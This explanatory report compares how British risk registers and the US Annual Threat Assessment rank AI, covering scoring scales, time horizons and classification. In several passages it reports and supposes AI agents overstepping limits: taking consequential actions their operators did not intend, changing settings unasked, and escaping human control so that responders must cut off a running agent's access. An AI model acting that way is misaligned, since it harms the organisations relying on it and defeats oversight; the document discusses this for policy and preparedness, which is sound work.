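# How national governments rank AI among security threats

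## What a national threat review is and what a rank means

A threat review is an official publication in which a government assesses the dangers facing its country. Intelligence agencies write some of these reviews and emergency-planning departments write others. Between them, the reviews cover war, terrorism, organised crime, pandemics, floods and power cuts, and many now include artificial intelligence (AI). A threat's rank is the priority a review gives it, and AI's rank varies a good deal between reviews. This is partly because officials judge AI differently, and partly because they write for different readers, look different distances ahead and keep different things secret.

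### Kinds of review

An intelligence assessment is a report that a country's intelligence agencies write, often for its legislature. In December 2020, the US Congress required the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the American agencies, to send the congressional intelligence and armed services committees an assessment of worldwide threats each year. The deadline is the first Monday in February, but the Director's office (ODNI) released the 2026 assessment on 18 March (Wang, *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*, 2026). ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) deals mainly with the coming year, but it also includes dangers where early attention might prevent something worse later.

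A risk register is a list of possible emergencies, each with a score for likelihood and another for impact. The UK Government published its current one, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July 2026 for people who have to prepare for emergencies, including businesses and voluntary groups. It contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Planners care less than intelligence officers do about who or what caused an emergency, because many different events can cut off the water or fill the hospitals, and the British government prepares for those consequences whatever the cause.

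Officials score each risk using a reasonable worst-case scenario, a severe but plausible version of the event, because a pandemic or a cyber attack could be mild or ruinous. In internal guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials explained that a common standard stops them from comparing the best case of one risk with the worst case of another. Whoever is responsible for a risk must support its scenario with information such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent, which is easier for floods than for a danger that has never occurred.

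The British register covers acute risks, which are single events that need an emergency response, such as a major fire or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks build over years and have no single starting event, and Britain covers them in a separate long-term analysis. The first such analysis, the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), covers 26 risks, including climate change, resistance to antibiotics and other antimicrobial drugs, and the effects of AI.

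The Cabinet Office, which coordinates British government, and the Government Office for Science wrote the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. They gave none of the 26 risks a probability, explaining that conventional scoring works less well for problems so systemic and long-lasting. Instead they reviewed the literature, ran workshops on possible futures and mapped which risks were most likely to interact. They also offer organisations an exercise for testing their own plans against a scenario that runs from one year ahead to twenty years and beyond. The analysis describes each risk without ranking it against the others, so it doesn't show whether AI is above or below climate change.

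In a security strategy, a government assesses threats and sets out its policy for dealing with them, and that policy can shape other reviews. American law requires the intelligence agencies to keep the strategy they write every four years consistent with the latest national security strategy. In its 2026 threat assessment, ODNI cites the security strategy on the country's military and geographical advantages and concludes that these make some threats to the homeland less acute. Readers therefore can't treat the same priorities in both documents as two independent judgements.

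Heads of intelligence services also speak in public about the threats they see. Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gives such a speech every year. In October 2026 he called Russia "aggressor number one" and then discussed Iran, terrorism and AI, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). Speeches are quicker to produce than registers and can cover recent events. But speakers rank threats only by how they describe them, and they need not say what period a warning covers.

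### Public and classified versions

The public version of a review is usually based on a classified one. Britain's register is the external version of the internal National Security Risk Assessment. In the United States, the yearly report must be unclassified, but the U.S. Code allows a classified annex to protect intelligence sources and methods. Members of Congress can question the Director in an open hearing, then discuss the classified parts in a closed one immediately afterwards.

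The UK Government acknowledges in its 2026 guide that its risk register omits some highly sensitive areas to do with conflict. Officials name other risks but withhold their scores. An earlier edition of the register describes the likely civilian deaths and economic damage from a missile and cyber attack on the British mainland or overseas territories. The Cabinet Office's *Conventional attack on the UK mainland or overseas territories* notes only that this risk's position among the others "is held at a higher classification".

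Officials can also hide a score by averaging or grouping. The UK Government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 3* (2015) says that officials merged some risks, particularly terrorist and other malicious attacks, into broad categories to avoid showing their exact positions. A reader who looks only at a group's score can miss the worst case in it. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, found that one edition of the register gave cyber attacks on infrastructure a "moderate" impact as a group, but rated a separate scenario, the failure of the national electricity grid, as "catastrophic".

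The long-term analysis is also incomplete. It lists end-to-end encryption, which keeps messages unreadable to everyone except sender and recipient, as a chronic risk, but marks it with an asterisk and gives it no chapter. It says only that the analysis of encryption is under review.

Most of these omissions concern hostile acts, because describing a flood doesn't help an enemy. Public registers therefore cover natural hazards and accidents more completely than attacks. A missing entry for AI doesn't necessarily mean that officials judged the danger small. They may have put it in another document, lacked the evidence to write a scenario, or written one and kept it secret.

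### Three ways to rank a threat

A review can rank a threat by a score, by its order in the document or by explicit wording.

Scores are the most formal way to rank threats. British officials place each risk on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other, and the most serious risks are high on both. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, they combine three judgements about a malicious act into a single percentage, so that a terrorist attack can appear on the same grid as a heatwave.

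The order in which threats appear is a much weaker guide to priority unless the government explains it. In the foreword to the American assessment, ODNI explains that threats to the homeland come first and the rest are organized by type and region. The first position therefore indicates priority, but the later ones mostly reflect how the report is organized. Africa is last in the contents because it is the last of the regions, and ODNI does not describe it in the foreword as the least dangerous.

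A review can rank threats explicitly with a phrase such as "top concerns", which ODNI applies to a short list that includes drug trafficking, migration, terrorism and competition between major powers. British ministers once used a stricter explicit ranking. According to the UK Government's *Fact Sheet 2*, they used an assessment that looked 20 years ahead to sort the most important risks into three tiers, and put four of them in Tier 1, the highest priorities for the next five years.

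A risk's number in a national register can differ widely from its rank by score. In Britain's 2026 register, a pandemic is number 56, while terrorist attacks in public places are number 3. Yet a pandemic ties only with failure of the water supply for the highest score, with the maximum impact of 5 and a likelihood of 4. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), a commentary for people who plan for business disruption, names those two as the most severe risks in the register. The numbering seems to follow subject, with terrorism early in the list and weather and disease late.

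Official wording about pandemics also varies. The UK Government calls a future pandemic "one of our most significant risks", which is milder than its score would justify. UKHSA, the British health security agency, calls respiratory infections with pandemic potential "our greatest threat", but its report compares them only with other health hazards. The American assessment has no heading for pandemics in its contents. Readers can rely on the score to compare risks within the British register, but the number only identifies an entry, and the meaning of each phrase depends on what it compares the pandemic with.

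### Time horizons

A time horizon is the period over which officials judge a threat, and its length alone can change a rank. Suppose a disaster has a steady 2 per cent chance of happening each year. The chance of at least one such disaster within ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. On the British five-point scale, the same disaster would score 3 for likelihood over one year and 4 over ten.

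A threat's rank can also depend on the period a review covers, because many dangers grow over time. ODNI expects the number of missiles able to strike the United States to rise from more than 3,000 today to more than 16,000 by 2035. It also warns of a quantum computer powerful enough to break the encryption that protects banking and government records. No country has built one yet, so an analyst could sensibly put it near the bottom of a list for the next twelve months and near the top of a list for the next ten years. Two reviews contradict each other only if they disagree about the same event over the same period.

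The two lists may also differ because they inform different decisions. A one-year review helps officials decide where to send investigators and what to guard now. A review covering a longer period helps with decisions that take years to produce results, such as replacing encryption or training specialists. A distant danger may deserve a high rank in that review because the remedy is slow.

Time horizons can differ even within a single document. British officials assess the likelihood of malicious risks over two years and of all others over five, because they judge that hostile threats change faster, but they plot both on the same matrix. The matrix only partly allows the like-for-like comparison the Cabinet Office describes, because two risks in the same square can differ more than twofold in how likely they are in a given year. If the yearly chance is steady, a 10 per cent likelihood works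 out at about 5 per cent a year for a cyber attack and about 2 per cent a year for a flood.

### Terms for AI's place in a review

An amplifier makes existing threats more likely or more harmful, but officials do not count it as a threat itself. The UK Government describes AI roughly this way when it discusses cyber attacks. AI can automate an attack, speed it up and let less skilled people carry it out, but the listed threat is still the cyber attack. A distinct threat is a danger that would remain even if no existing adversary used the technology. The same technology can be both. Reuters reports that McCallum said AI was "supercharging" the contest between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, and that it also presented a risk in itself.

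"Chronic risk" and "amplifier" are different ideas. The British analysis stresses that chronic risks make emergencies more likely, as when climate change brings more severe weather, but the UK Government also states that they cause harms of their own. Its classification of AI as a chronic risk describes how the danger develops over time and leaves open whether AI is a distinct threat.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The British government concentrated on it in its long-term analysis of July 2025, while noting that many of the same risks apply to other AI systems. Different models count as frontier as the technology develops, so the ones the government had in mind then were not the ones in use when it published its next register a year later.

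Loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily regain control. It is the clearest candidate for a distinct threat because it needs no hostile state or terrorist. ODNI's 2026 assessment touches on the subject, saying it is essential that humans keep control of the machines. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a February 2026 exchange in which a British member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The minister, Dan Jarvis, did not promise to include them, but replied that the government kept all the register's risks under review and already treated AI as a chronic risk.

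## How Britain scores risks and where AI falls

Britain's National Risk Register takes its scores from the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). Officials can score a danger only after they have described it as an event, estimated its likelihood and judged how much harm it would do. AI has been in the registers since at least 2023, but as a long-term trend and as something that helps people attack computer systems. This is largely because of the scoring method.

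### Choosing a risk and writing its scenario

To identify what could go wrong, officials first consult scientists, independent experts, emergency responders and the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, according to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a Cabinet Office progress report. Each risk has an owner, the department that deals with the subject day to day. The owner assesses the risk and must make sure plans for it exist.

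The Cabinet Office describes the NSRA as a representative range of risks, so it isn't meant to be a complete list. Because planners prepare for consequences more than for causes, two dangers with the same consequences may need only one entry. For example, if either a foreign intelligence service or a malfunctioning AI system could shut down a water company, separate scenarios would be of little use to the people who send out water tankers.

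The owner then writes the reasonable worst-case scenario, which leaves out highly unlikely extremes, according to the UK Government's 2026 guide. For river flooding, officials imagine two weeks of flooding in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks. For a pandemic, they assume that up to half the population falls ill.

According to internal guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, owners may set a scenario in one place, such as London, even though the same thing could happen elsewhere with a different likelihood or impact. Each scenario represents a range of possible events, but officials score only the scenario itself. The worst plausible cyber attack can therefore have a low likelihood score even if dozens of smaller attacks happen every year.

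### The likelihood and impact scales

Officials estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the assessment period, which is two years for malicious risks and five for all others. They convert that percentage into a score from 1 to 5 and also score impact from 1 to 5. The table shows both scales from the 2026 register. The yearly figures follow from the official bands if the chance is the same every year.

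| Score | Likelihood in the period | Yearly chance, malicious risks | Yearly chance, other risks | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 25% | over 13.4% | over 5.6% | Catastrophic |
| 4 | 5–25% | 2.5–13.4% | 1.0–5.6% | Significant |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.5–2.5% | 0.2–1.0% | Moderate |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.1–0.5% | 0.04–0.2% | Limited |
| 1 | under 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.04% | Minor |

The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments*, an online version of an earlier register, uses the same bands and labels, so readers can compare scores between editions. In each of the middle bands, the upper limit is five times the lower one. Such wide bands let officials show rare and common dangers together, but they make the scale coarse.

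The risk's owner works out the percentage for a flood or an industrial accident from data, modelling and expert analysis. For a hostile act, officials judge how vulnerable the target is and whether anyone has the intent and ability to attack it, as ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security compared to that of chemical weapons* reported of the 2023 register. These judgements rely more on intelligence than statistics and can change within months.

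Officials score impact by considering seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. The score depends mainly on the most severe consequences, so a risk that would ruin only the economy can score as high as one that would do serious damage of every kind.

Panels of outside experts then challenge the owner's work. Their members come from industry, local organisations, charities and universities as well as government. Each panel has an independent chair. The UK Government says this mix of people helps it avoid groupthink. A separate panel considers whether a risk would make some people newly vulnerable or worsen existing inequalities.

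The last step is to place the risk on the matrix, where the numbers are clearer than their labels. In its guide, the UK Government calls a 5 to 25 per cent likelihood "High", but Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes the same range as "highly unlikely". Both descriptions are defensible, because an 80 per cent chance that something will not happen reassures a journalist but alarms someone who runs a hospital.

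### A worked example: an attack on a data centre

The new scenarios in the 2026 register include a cyber attack on data infrastructure. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the scenario is a sophisticated attack on one or more colocation data centres, where many companies rent space for their servers. The attackers take customer data, intellectual property or details of how organisations operate. Recovery takes several days to weeks, though restoring the information could take years. Officials put the likelihood at 5 to 25 per cent and the impact at "moderate", with up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

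On the matrix, the attack has a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 3. The general entry for cyber attacks has the same scores. A pandemic has the same likelihood but an impact of 5.

The UK Government also has a new entry for national disruption to data infrastructure, which it groups with accidents and system failures. It scores this entry 4 for impact, one level above the deliberate attack. Both score 4 for likelihood, but the attack's score covers a shorter period, so the attack is probably more likely in any given year.

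The attack would move up to impact 4 if it caused more than 200 deaths, costs in the billions, or severe enough harm of another kind, such as a long failure of essential services. If it spread from the data centre and brought down the whole electricity grid, it would be rated higher still, as "catastrophic".

The likelihood score would change only if officials put the chance of the attack within two years above 25 per cent or below 5 per cent. AI could therefore alter the real danger a good deal without changing the score. If officials estimate a 10 per cent chance and better AI tools then double it to 20 per cent, the attack still scores 4.

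AI can also both raise and lower the likelihood of an attack, because it makes less skilled attackers more capable but helps defenders make their systems less vulnerable. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), reported that two government trials had used AI to find and address 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 departments. Attackers may still have the advantage. In November 2026, the National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber chief* (2026) carried a warning that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

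The register scores malicious risks over two years as well, but the warning doesn't automatically push any entry into the top likelihood band. The warning is about AI-powered attacks in general, while the register's percentage is the likelihood of one very damaging attack, and many attempts could fail or do less harm.

At the same steady rate, the chance of the attack happening within ten years would be about 23 to 76 per cent, so it would almost certainly score 5 for likelihood even if AI made attackers no stronger.

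### What a position on the matrix can hide

Wide bands can put two risks in the wrong order. A risk with a 24 per cent chance of killing 190 people would cause about 46 deaths on average, and one with a 6 per cent chance of killing 210 people over the same period would cause about 13. Judged on deaths alone, the second would still rank higher, because both score 4 for likelihood, but 210 deaths is just enough to score 4 for impact and 190 is not.

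A single mark on the risk matrix can hide how unsure officials are. One scenario is a mass digital outage, based on the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disabled computers worldwide in July 2024. Infosecurity Magazine reports a likelihood from 1 per cent to more than 25 per cent and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. Those ranges cover nine of the matrix's 25 cells. The simplified matrix in the official guide shows the outage only in the central cell of the nine, at likelihood 4 and impact 4.

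The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), the press release for the new edition, describes the register as a planning tool that helps professionals to prepare. Officials don't present it as a forecast, and a rough position for each risk may be good enough for planning. A hospital needs backup generators whether the chance of a long power cut is 6 per cent or 16 per cent. The register's weaknesses matter more to someone who wants to know whether AI is a bigger danger than it was three years ago.

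ITPro reported that officials gave cyber attacks on infrastructure an impact score of 3 in the 2023 register, and the general cyber entry still has a 3 in 2026, although AI improved greatly in between. The score may be unchanged because better defences kept pace, because the worst plausible attack was always about this bad, or because the harm grew but stayed within the range that a 3 covers.

### AI in the registers from 2023 to 2026

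In the foreword to its *National Risk Register* (2023), the UK government wrote that technologies such as AI were bringing opportunities and also "a number of risks". It listed AI among the chronic risks, which have their own short section after the matrix, so AI had no cell in the matrix. The *National Risk Register* (2025) kept this arrangement.

The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025 gave AI more space. Its entry "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence (AI)" is one of four under technology and cyber security. The other three cover cyber threats, growing reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of a few global technology companies. AI is relevant to all three, so its own entry is only part of its presence in the analysis. The entry is four pages long, the same as the one on climate change, so even its length doesn't indicate a rank.

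Chronic risks can still affect the scores. At each update of the NSRA, the UK Government requires risk owners to provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, show up in emergencies and make them worse. In *Climate Change* (2025), a parliamentary answer, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis explained that such trends could change both the likelihood and the impact of the risks in the register. If AI makes an attack on a water company more likely, the owner of that risk is supposed to raise its percentage likelihood.

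The July 2026 edition is the clearest case of AI influencing the list itself. In its press release, the Cabinet Office announced seven new risks, including cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, and linked these attacks to AI's rapid spread and growing sophistication. Darren Jones, the minister who presented the register to Parliament, said AI offered criminals new ways to carry out cyber attacks.

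The official count of seven is slightly puzzling, because the press release and the guide between them name eight. Besides the three cyber attacks, they are:

- interference in democratic processes
- digital resilience failure, the mass outage scenario
- disruption to data infrastructure
- severe disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the gas transmission network

None of the eight is specifically an AI risk, although AI could contribute to several. For example, the entry on democratic interference covers the "deterioration of the online information space", according to Infosecurity Magazine. The Cabinet Office warned separately that realistic AI deepfakes were spreading false news faster than ever. A deepfake could therefore help cause an emergency that officials score as interference.

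The official guide to the 2026 register does not score AI separately or place it on the matrix. In the guide, the UK Government still treats AI as a chronic risk and says it monitors how AI affects the risks in the register. Officials therefore appear to count AI as a cause of other emergencies rather than an emergency in its own right, though they may have scored an AI emergency in the classified version.

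The same is true at the local level. England has 38 local resilience forums, partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies that write risk registers for their own areas. In the guide, the UK Government gives examples of the forums' priorities. Nottinghamshire and Gloucestershire mention cyber security, and Thames Valley mentions growing reliance on technology, but none of the examples mentions AI.

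### The parliamentary question on loss of control

In February 2026, Iqbal Mohamed, an independent member of Parliament, asked whether the next register would include loss of control, according to Parallel Parliament. Jarvis replied five days later that AI is classed as a chronic risk and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps its own AI risk register. According to Parallel Parliament, he said the department's register covers AI risks to national security, defence, the economy and society, and includes loss-of-control scenarios.

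British officials have therefore already written scenarios for loss of control of AI, which weakens any claim that the subject is too vague for such planning. Jarvis gave no scores from the department's register and did not say whether it uses the same scales, so nobody outside government can compare loss of control with a pandemic or a grid failure.

A separate register is defensible because the science department has closer contact with the people who test AI systems and can revise its scenarios without waiting for the next national edition. But local planners and businesses work from the national register. A water company that follows it will prepare for hackers, but may never consider what to do if its own AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, changes settings without being asked.

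### Where the method fits AI badly

A single entry for "AI" would be hard to score because AI can do harm in too many ways for one scenario to represent them. In his October statement alone, Narayan mentioned fraud with deepfakes, blackmail with faked nude images, cyber attacks and agents that go beyond their instructions. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, points out that experts also disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are.

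Officials have solved this problem before by splitting a subject into separate entries. They list cyber attacks on data centres, water companies and the police separately, and have three entries for different kinds of flood. They could do the same for AI, starting with a narrow risk such as an agent that disables a large hospital group's systems during routine maintenance. That would meet the government's definition of an acute risk because it would be a single event with a beginning and would need an emergency response.

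Likelihood is harder to score because officials usually start from how often something has happened, and AI agents have been in wide use for only a short time. Narayan (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026) told Parliament in September 2026 about several incidents from that summer in which agents took consequential actions their operators had not intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had each reported cases. These incidents give officials something to count, but they don't directly show how often a much worse one would occur.

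The count is also incomplete, because British law does not require companies to report such incidents. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of mandatory reporting as one of ten gaps in Britain's AI safety arrangements. Narayan said in October that the government was considering how organisations could identify and report near misses, or accidents that almost happened. Airlines and nuclear operators learn a great deal from near misses, and reports of them would give the scorers a better basis for a percentage than they have now.

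Even a full record would soon be out of date. Narayan told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. If the length kept doubling every five months, the tasks would be about 28 times as long after two years, the period officials use for malicious risks. After five years, the period they use for accidents, the tasks would be about 4,000 times as long, but that is too far ahead for the extrapolation to be worth much.

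Loss of control over AI is awkward to classify. It has no hostile person behind it, so by the usual rule officials would assess it over five years, as they do floods and gas leaks. But they assess hostile threats over a shorter period because those change quickly, and AI changes at least as fast as terrorist groups do.

Elsewhere in the register, officials score the risk of a nuclear miscalculation between countries other than Britain and its allies, although no country has ever launched a nuclear attack by mistake. In the guide's matrix it has a likelihood of 3, or 1 to 5 per cent, and an impact of 4. Any such number must rest almost entirely on judgement. Experts could make a similar judgement about AI. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) reports that 64 experts have already applied the British method to AI threats in Australia.

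They could not make the number precise. The range for a mass digital outage already covers nine cells of the matrix, and a range for loss of control might cover most of it. A planner could not set priorities from a range that wide, but including it would at least show the uncertainty, whereas a missing entry can look like a judgement that the danger is small.

The committee found that Britain has not defined which harms from AI are acceptable or what level of risk should prompt action. The impact scale can rank 300 deaths as worse than 100, but ministers still have to decide what chance of 300 deaths would justify keeping an AI system out of hospitals, and Parliament has to hold them to that decision.

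Officials give chronic risks no score, so the owners of other risks have to account for AI one entry at a time. This can also hide AI's combined effect. Suppose ten unconnected emergencies each have a 10 per cent chance of happening. The chance of at least one is about 65 per cent. If AI raises each to 15 per cent, the chance of at least one rises to about 80 per cent, and the expected number of emergencies rises by half. No single owner would see much change, and the matrix would look the same because all ten would still score 4.

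The calculation also assumes that the emergencies are independent, and AI could make them less so. Many organisations may use the same model, and a flaw in it could cause problems in all of them on the same day. In another parliamentary answer, *National Security*, Jarvis (2026) said that policy makers look for linked and compound risks at every update.

The best argument for leaving AI out is still that planners prepare for consequences, whatever the cause. A cyber attack by a criminal who used AI, for example, does much the same damage as one without it. The argument is weaker for loss of control. Tankers and generators would help the public, but if an agent is still running, responders also have to find it, work out what it can reach and cut off its access before repairs are safe. They may need help from the company that built the model, which may be abroad.

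### Covid-19 as a test of the method

The Covid-19 pandemic has been the most severe test of this method. Officials had for years ranked pandemic influenza among the gravest risks to the country, so they had foreseen the danger of a pandemic. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". It found that officials had relied too much on a single scenario, an influenza outbreak, and had planned more for coping with a disease's effects than for stopping its spread.

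The Inquiry recommended that governments across the UK stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios. It said they should consider a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk, look at how risks combine, and assess long-term dangers as well as immediate ones.

In its 2026 progress report, the Cabinet Office acknowledges that officials had based the old pandemic scenario on influenza, and says that they now consider all five routes by which infections spread. The government has also held its largest pandemic exercise and written guidance on people whom an emergency might hit especially hard. In the current register, officials plan for "disease X", an illness caused by a pathogen that nobody has yet identified.

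Other changes give the Inquiry some of what it wanted. The register's linked scenarios cover combinations of risks, and the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published a year after the Inquiry's report, covers long-term risks. The government has done less about the Inquiry's central criticism. The Cabinet Office still describes the register as containing a reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk, although a subject such as flooding can have several entries.

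Disease X is a useful precedent for AI. Officials do not know what the pathogen will be or when it will appear, but they chose an infection rate, gave the scenario a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent and built plans around it. They have a long history of pandemics to draw on but no comparable history for AI, so a score for loss of control would be much less reliable.

The mistake over influenza is the more worrying parallel, because a high score did not help much when the scenario had the wrong features. British officials now give cyber attacks a fairly high score and expect AI to make them worse, but their scenarios describe human attackers who want to steal data or cause damage. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions might do similar harm at first, but nobody could deter it, negotiate with it or arrest its operator for ordering the attack. In October 2026, almost eight months after Mohamed's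 question, Narayan told Parliament that the government was taking the "first steps" towards a plan for such incidents.

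## Where the US Annual Threat Assessment places AI

In the US Annual Threat Assessment, AI's rank depends on where intelligence agencies discuss it and how they describe it, because they do not score threats using a risk matrix and reasonable worst-case scenarios, as British planners do. The March 2026 assessment gave AI its own heading in a chapter on technology but did not include it in the list of top concerns for the American homeland.

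### How the agencies write the assessment

The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts inside ODNI, prepares the report, which Congress requires each year. The council's members, the National Intelligence Officers, work with analysts across the agencies, according to the 2024 edition. ODNI told the Senate in March 2025 that the report's findings were the collective assessment of 18 intelligence elements, including the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which studies foreign militaries.

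The Annual Threat Assessment is a collective report, but it can include disagreements between agencies. The 2024 edition included three positions on the origin of Covid-19. The National Intelligence Council and four agencies judged that it most likely began with an infected animal, the FBI and the Department of Energy thought a laboratory incident most likely, and the CIA and one other agency were undecided. The passages on AI in the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions include no such split, so outsiders can't tell whether the agencies agree about AI or merely settled on wording that none of them objected to.

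ODNI wrote in the 2025 foreword that the council had worked closely with the agencies, the rest of government, and "foreign and external partners and experts". The 2026 foreword mentions only the agencies and the government. This may be only a change of wording, but outside experts matter more for AI than for most subjects because private companies build the most capable models.

Each edition has a cut-off date for new information. For the 2026 edition it was 14 March, four days before publication. For the 2024 edition it was 22 January, seven weeks before ODNI (2024) announced the release on 11 March. AI changes fast enough for such gaps to matter. The 2026 edition, for example, came out before that summer's incidents in which AI agents took actions their operators had not intended.

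The order of topics follows the president's National Security Strategy. Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard told senators that the agencies were using the strategy's "structure of priorities" (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026). In the written version of her testimony, ODNI (2026) adds that geography affects how the agencies prioritise threats, which may be why the Western Hemisphere comes first among the regions. In 2024 ODNI warned that the order of topics did not necessarily show their importance. It dropped that sentence in 2025 and did not restore it in 2026.

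All three editions focus mainly on the next year, which favours dangers that are already doing harm. The agencies don't keep strictly to that period, though, and in the 2026 passage on AI they write about "the coming years" and a Chinese goal for 2030.

### AI in the 2026 edition

The agencies' top concerns for the homeland are transnational organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist ideology and terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction. ODNI does not list AI among them or mention it anywhere in the homeland chapter.

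One likely reason is that officials can count the harm from several of the listed dangers. Fentanyl and other synthetic opioids killed more than 38,000 people in the United States in the year to September 2025, and a terrorist killed 15 in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025. ODNI gives no deaths, financial losses or named incidents for AI. But this can't be the whole explanation, because weapons of mass destruction are on the list and ODNI reports no American deaths from them in the period. The agencies have long experience of judging the danger of such weapons by what an enemy could do with them.

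The next chapter, "Technological Challenges", covers AI and quantum computing. The AI part is about 360 words long, roughly one page in a report of more than 30. Much of it is about competition with China. ODNI calls China "the most capable competitor" in AI and says it aims to replace the United States as global leader by 2030. ODNI lists China's strengths as its skilled workers, large datasets, government funding and foreign partnerships.

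ODNI warns there that the United States could lose an economic and military lead. Such a loss is hard to compare with a terrorist attack because it would happen gradually and no single event would mark it. The same advance in AI could also be a threat or an advantage, depending on whether a Chinese or an American company makes it.

The same competition extends to chips, because developers need advanced ones to train the largest models and only a few regions can design and make them. ODNI therefore describes domestic chip production as an economic and geopolitical priority for both countries. In the assessment's discussion of Taiwan, ODNI also warns that a conflict there could cut American access to semiconductor technology. That passage does not mention AI, but a long interruption would presumably slow AI development too.

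ODNI writes that AI has already influenced targeting and sped up decisions in recent conflicts, which it calls "a significant shift in the nature of modern warfare". It doesn't name the conflicts or the armies involved. Three pages later, in the chapter on military threats, it writes that the fundamental principles of warfare are unchanged. Both statements can be true if AI changes how fast armies find and strike targets without changing what wins wars. Still, a reader could quote the report to support either side of the argument over whether AI is transforming war.

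Only two of the fifteen sentences on AI concern human control. In one, ODNI calls it essential that people stay in control of the machines and of how AI is used. In the other, it warns that military and intelligence applications carry risks from "AI autonomy" that engineers should reduce before the applications are widely deployed. The same paragraph describes how AI helps intelligence analysts, so the warning seems to cover American systems as well as foreign ones, which is unusual in a report mostly about what adversaries might do.

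The passage on AI also lacks the words analysts normally use to show how sure they are, such as "probably" and "almost certainly", which ODNI uses elsewhere in the report. ODNI doesn't estimate how likely people are to lose control of a system or how much damage that would do. A British official would need both estimates to score the danger.

Outside this chapter, AI hardly appears. In the foreword, ODNI predicts that AI and quantum computing will significantly affect national security. It notes in the military pages that drones combined with commercial satellite images and AI will let many armies watch and target their enemies in real time. In the overview of China, it reports that Beijing wants to depend less on the United States for AI and semiconductors.

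ODNI does not mention AI in its pages on cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism or Russia. It reports that ransomware groups, which lock or steal data and demand payment, are moving to faster, more frequent attacks. It also warns that advances in gene editing and synthetic biology could produce new biological threats. It does not connect AI with either the ransomware attacks or the biological threats.

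When Gabbard presented the report to senators, she went further than it did on two points. She said AI would probably accelerate cyber threats, while also helping defenders, and cited an August 2025 case in which hackers used an AI tool for data extortion. She also spoke of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". This comes closer than anything in the report to treating AI as a distinct threat, because the machines themselves would do the harm. She gave no example of this and did not say how likely it was.

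Gabbard's written and spoken statements differ slightly. ODNI warns in the written one that wide adoption of AI "poses risks", but in the hearing Gabbard called them "serious risks". Because the threat has no score, that one adjective can make it sound noticeably bigger. She also left out China's 2030 goal in the hearing.

### How the treatment of AI changed from 2024 to 2026

The table compares the main passages on AI in the three editions. The word counts are approximate.

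| Edition | Where the main passage is | Length | AI-made disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | "Disruptive Technology", a heading shared with biotechnology | 200 words | Deepfakes in general, and Russian deepfakes in particular |
| 2025 | Technology pages under China and Russia, with no heading for AI | 110 words on China, 100 on Russia | Fake news and personas from China's military, and Russian deepfakes |
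| 2026 | "AI", in a chapter on technological challenges | 360 words | None |

AI therefore has more space and a clearer place than before, but comparing the 2026 report only with 2025 exaggerates the change. AI and biotechnology were already a major focus in 2024, as Jacob Taylor (2024) noted in *Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report*. In 2025, ODNI arranged almost the whole report by actor, starting with criminals and terrorists, followed by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. That layout had no obvious place for a technology that many actors use, so AI appeared under the countries using it. The 2026 layout includes subjects as well as countries.

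References to AI also became concentrated in fewer parts of the assessment. In 2024 ODNI mentioned AI in connection with Chinese missile guidance, Chinese spying, Russian influence campaigns and governments that harass their critics abroad. By 2026 most of those references were gone, and the pages on Russia contained less about AI than they had in 2024.

The content changed even more than the length. The 2024 passage is partly a list of risks, including AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons, but it also has an optimistic paragraph on how AI could speed up drug discovery. In 2025 ODNI focused more on what China and Russia were doing, such as Chinese mass surveillance and Russian equipment for stopping drones. The 2026 passage is about economic competition, combat and human control. The main passages of the previous two years contain nothing like its warnings about control.

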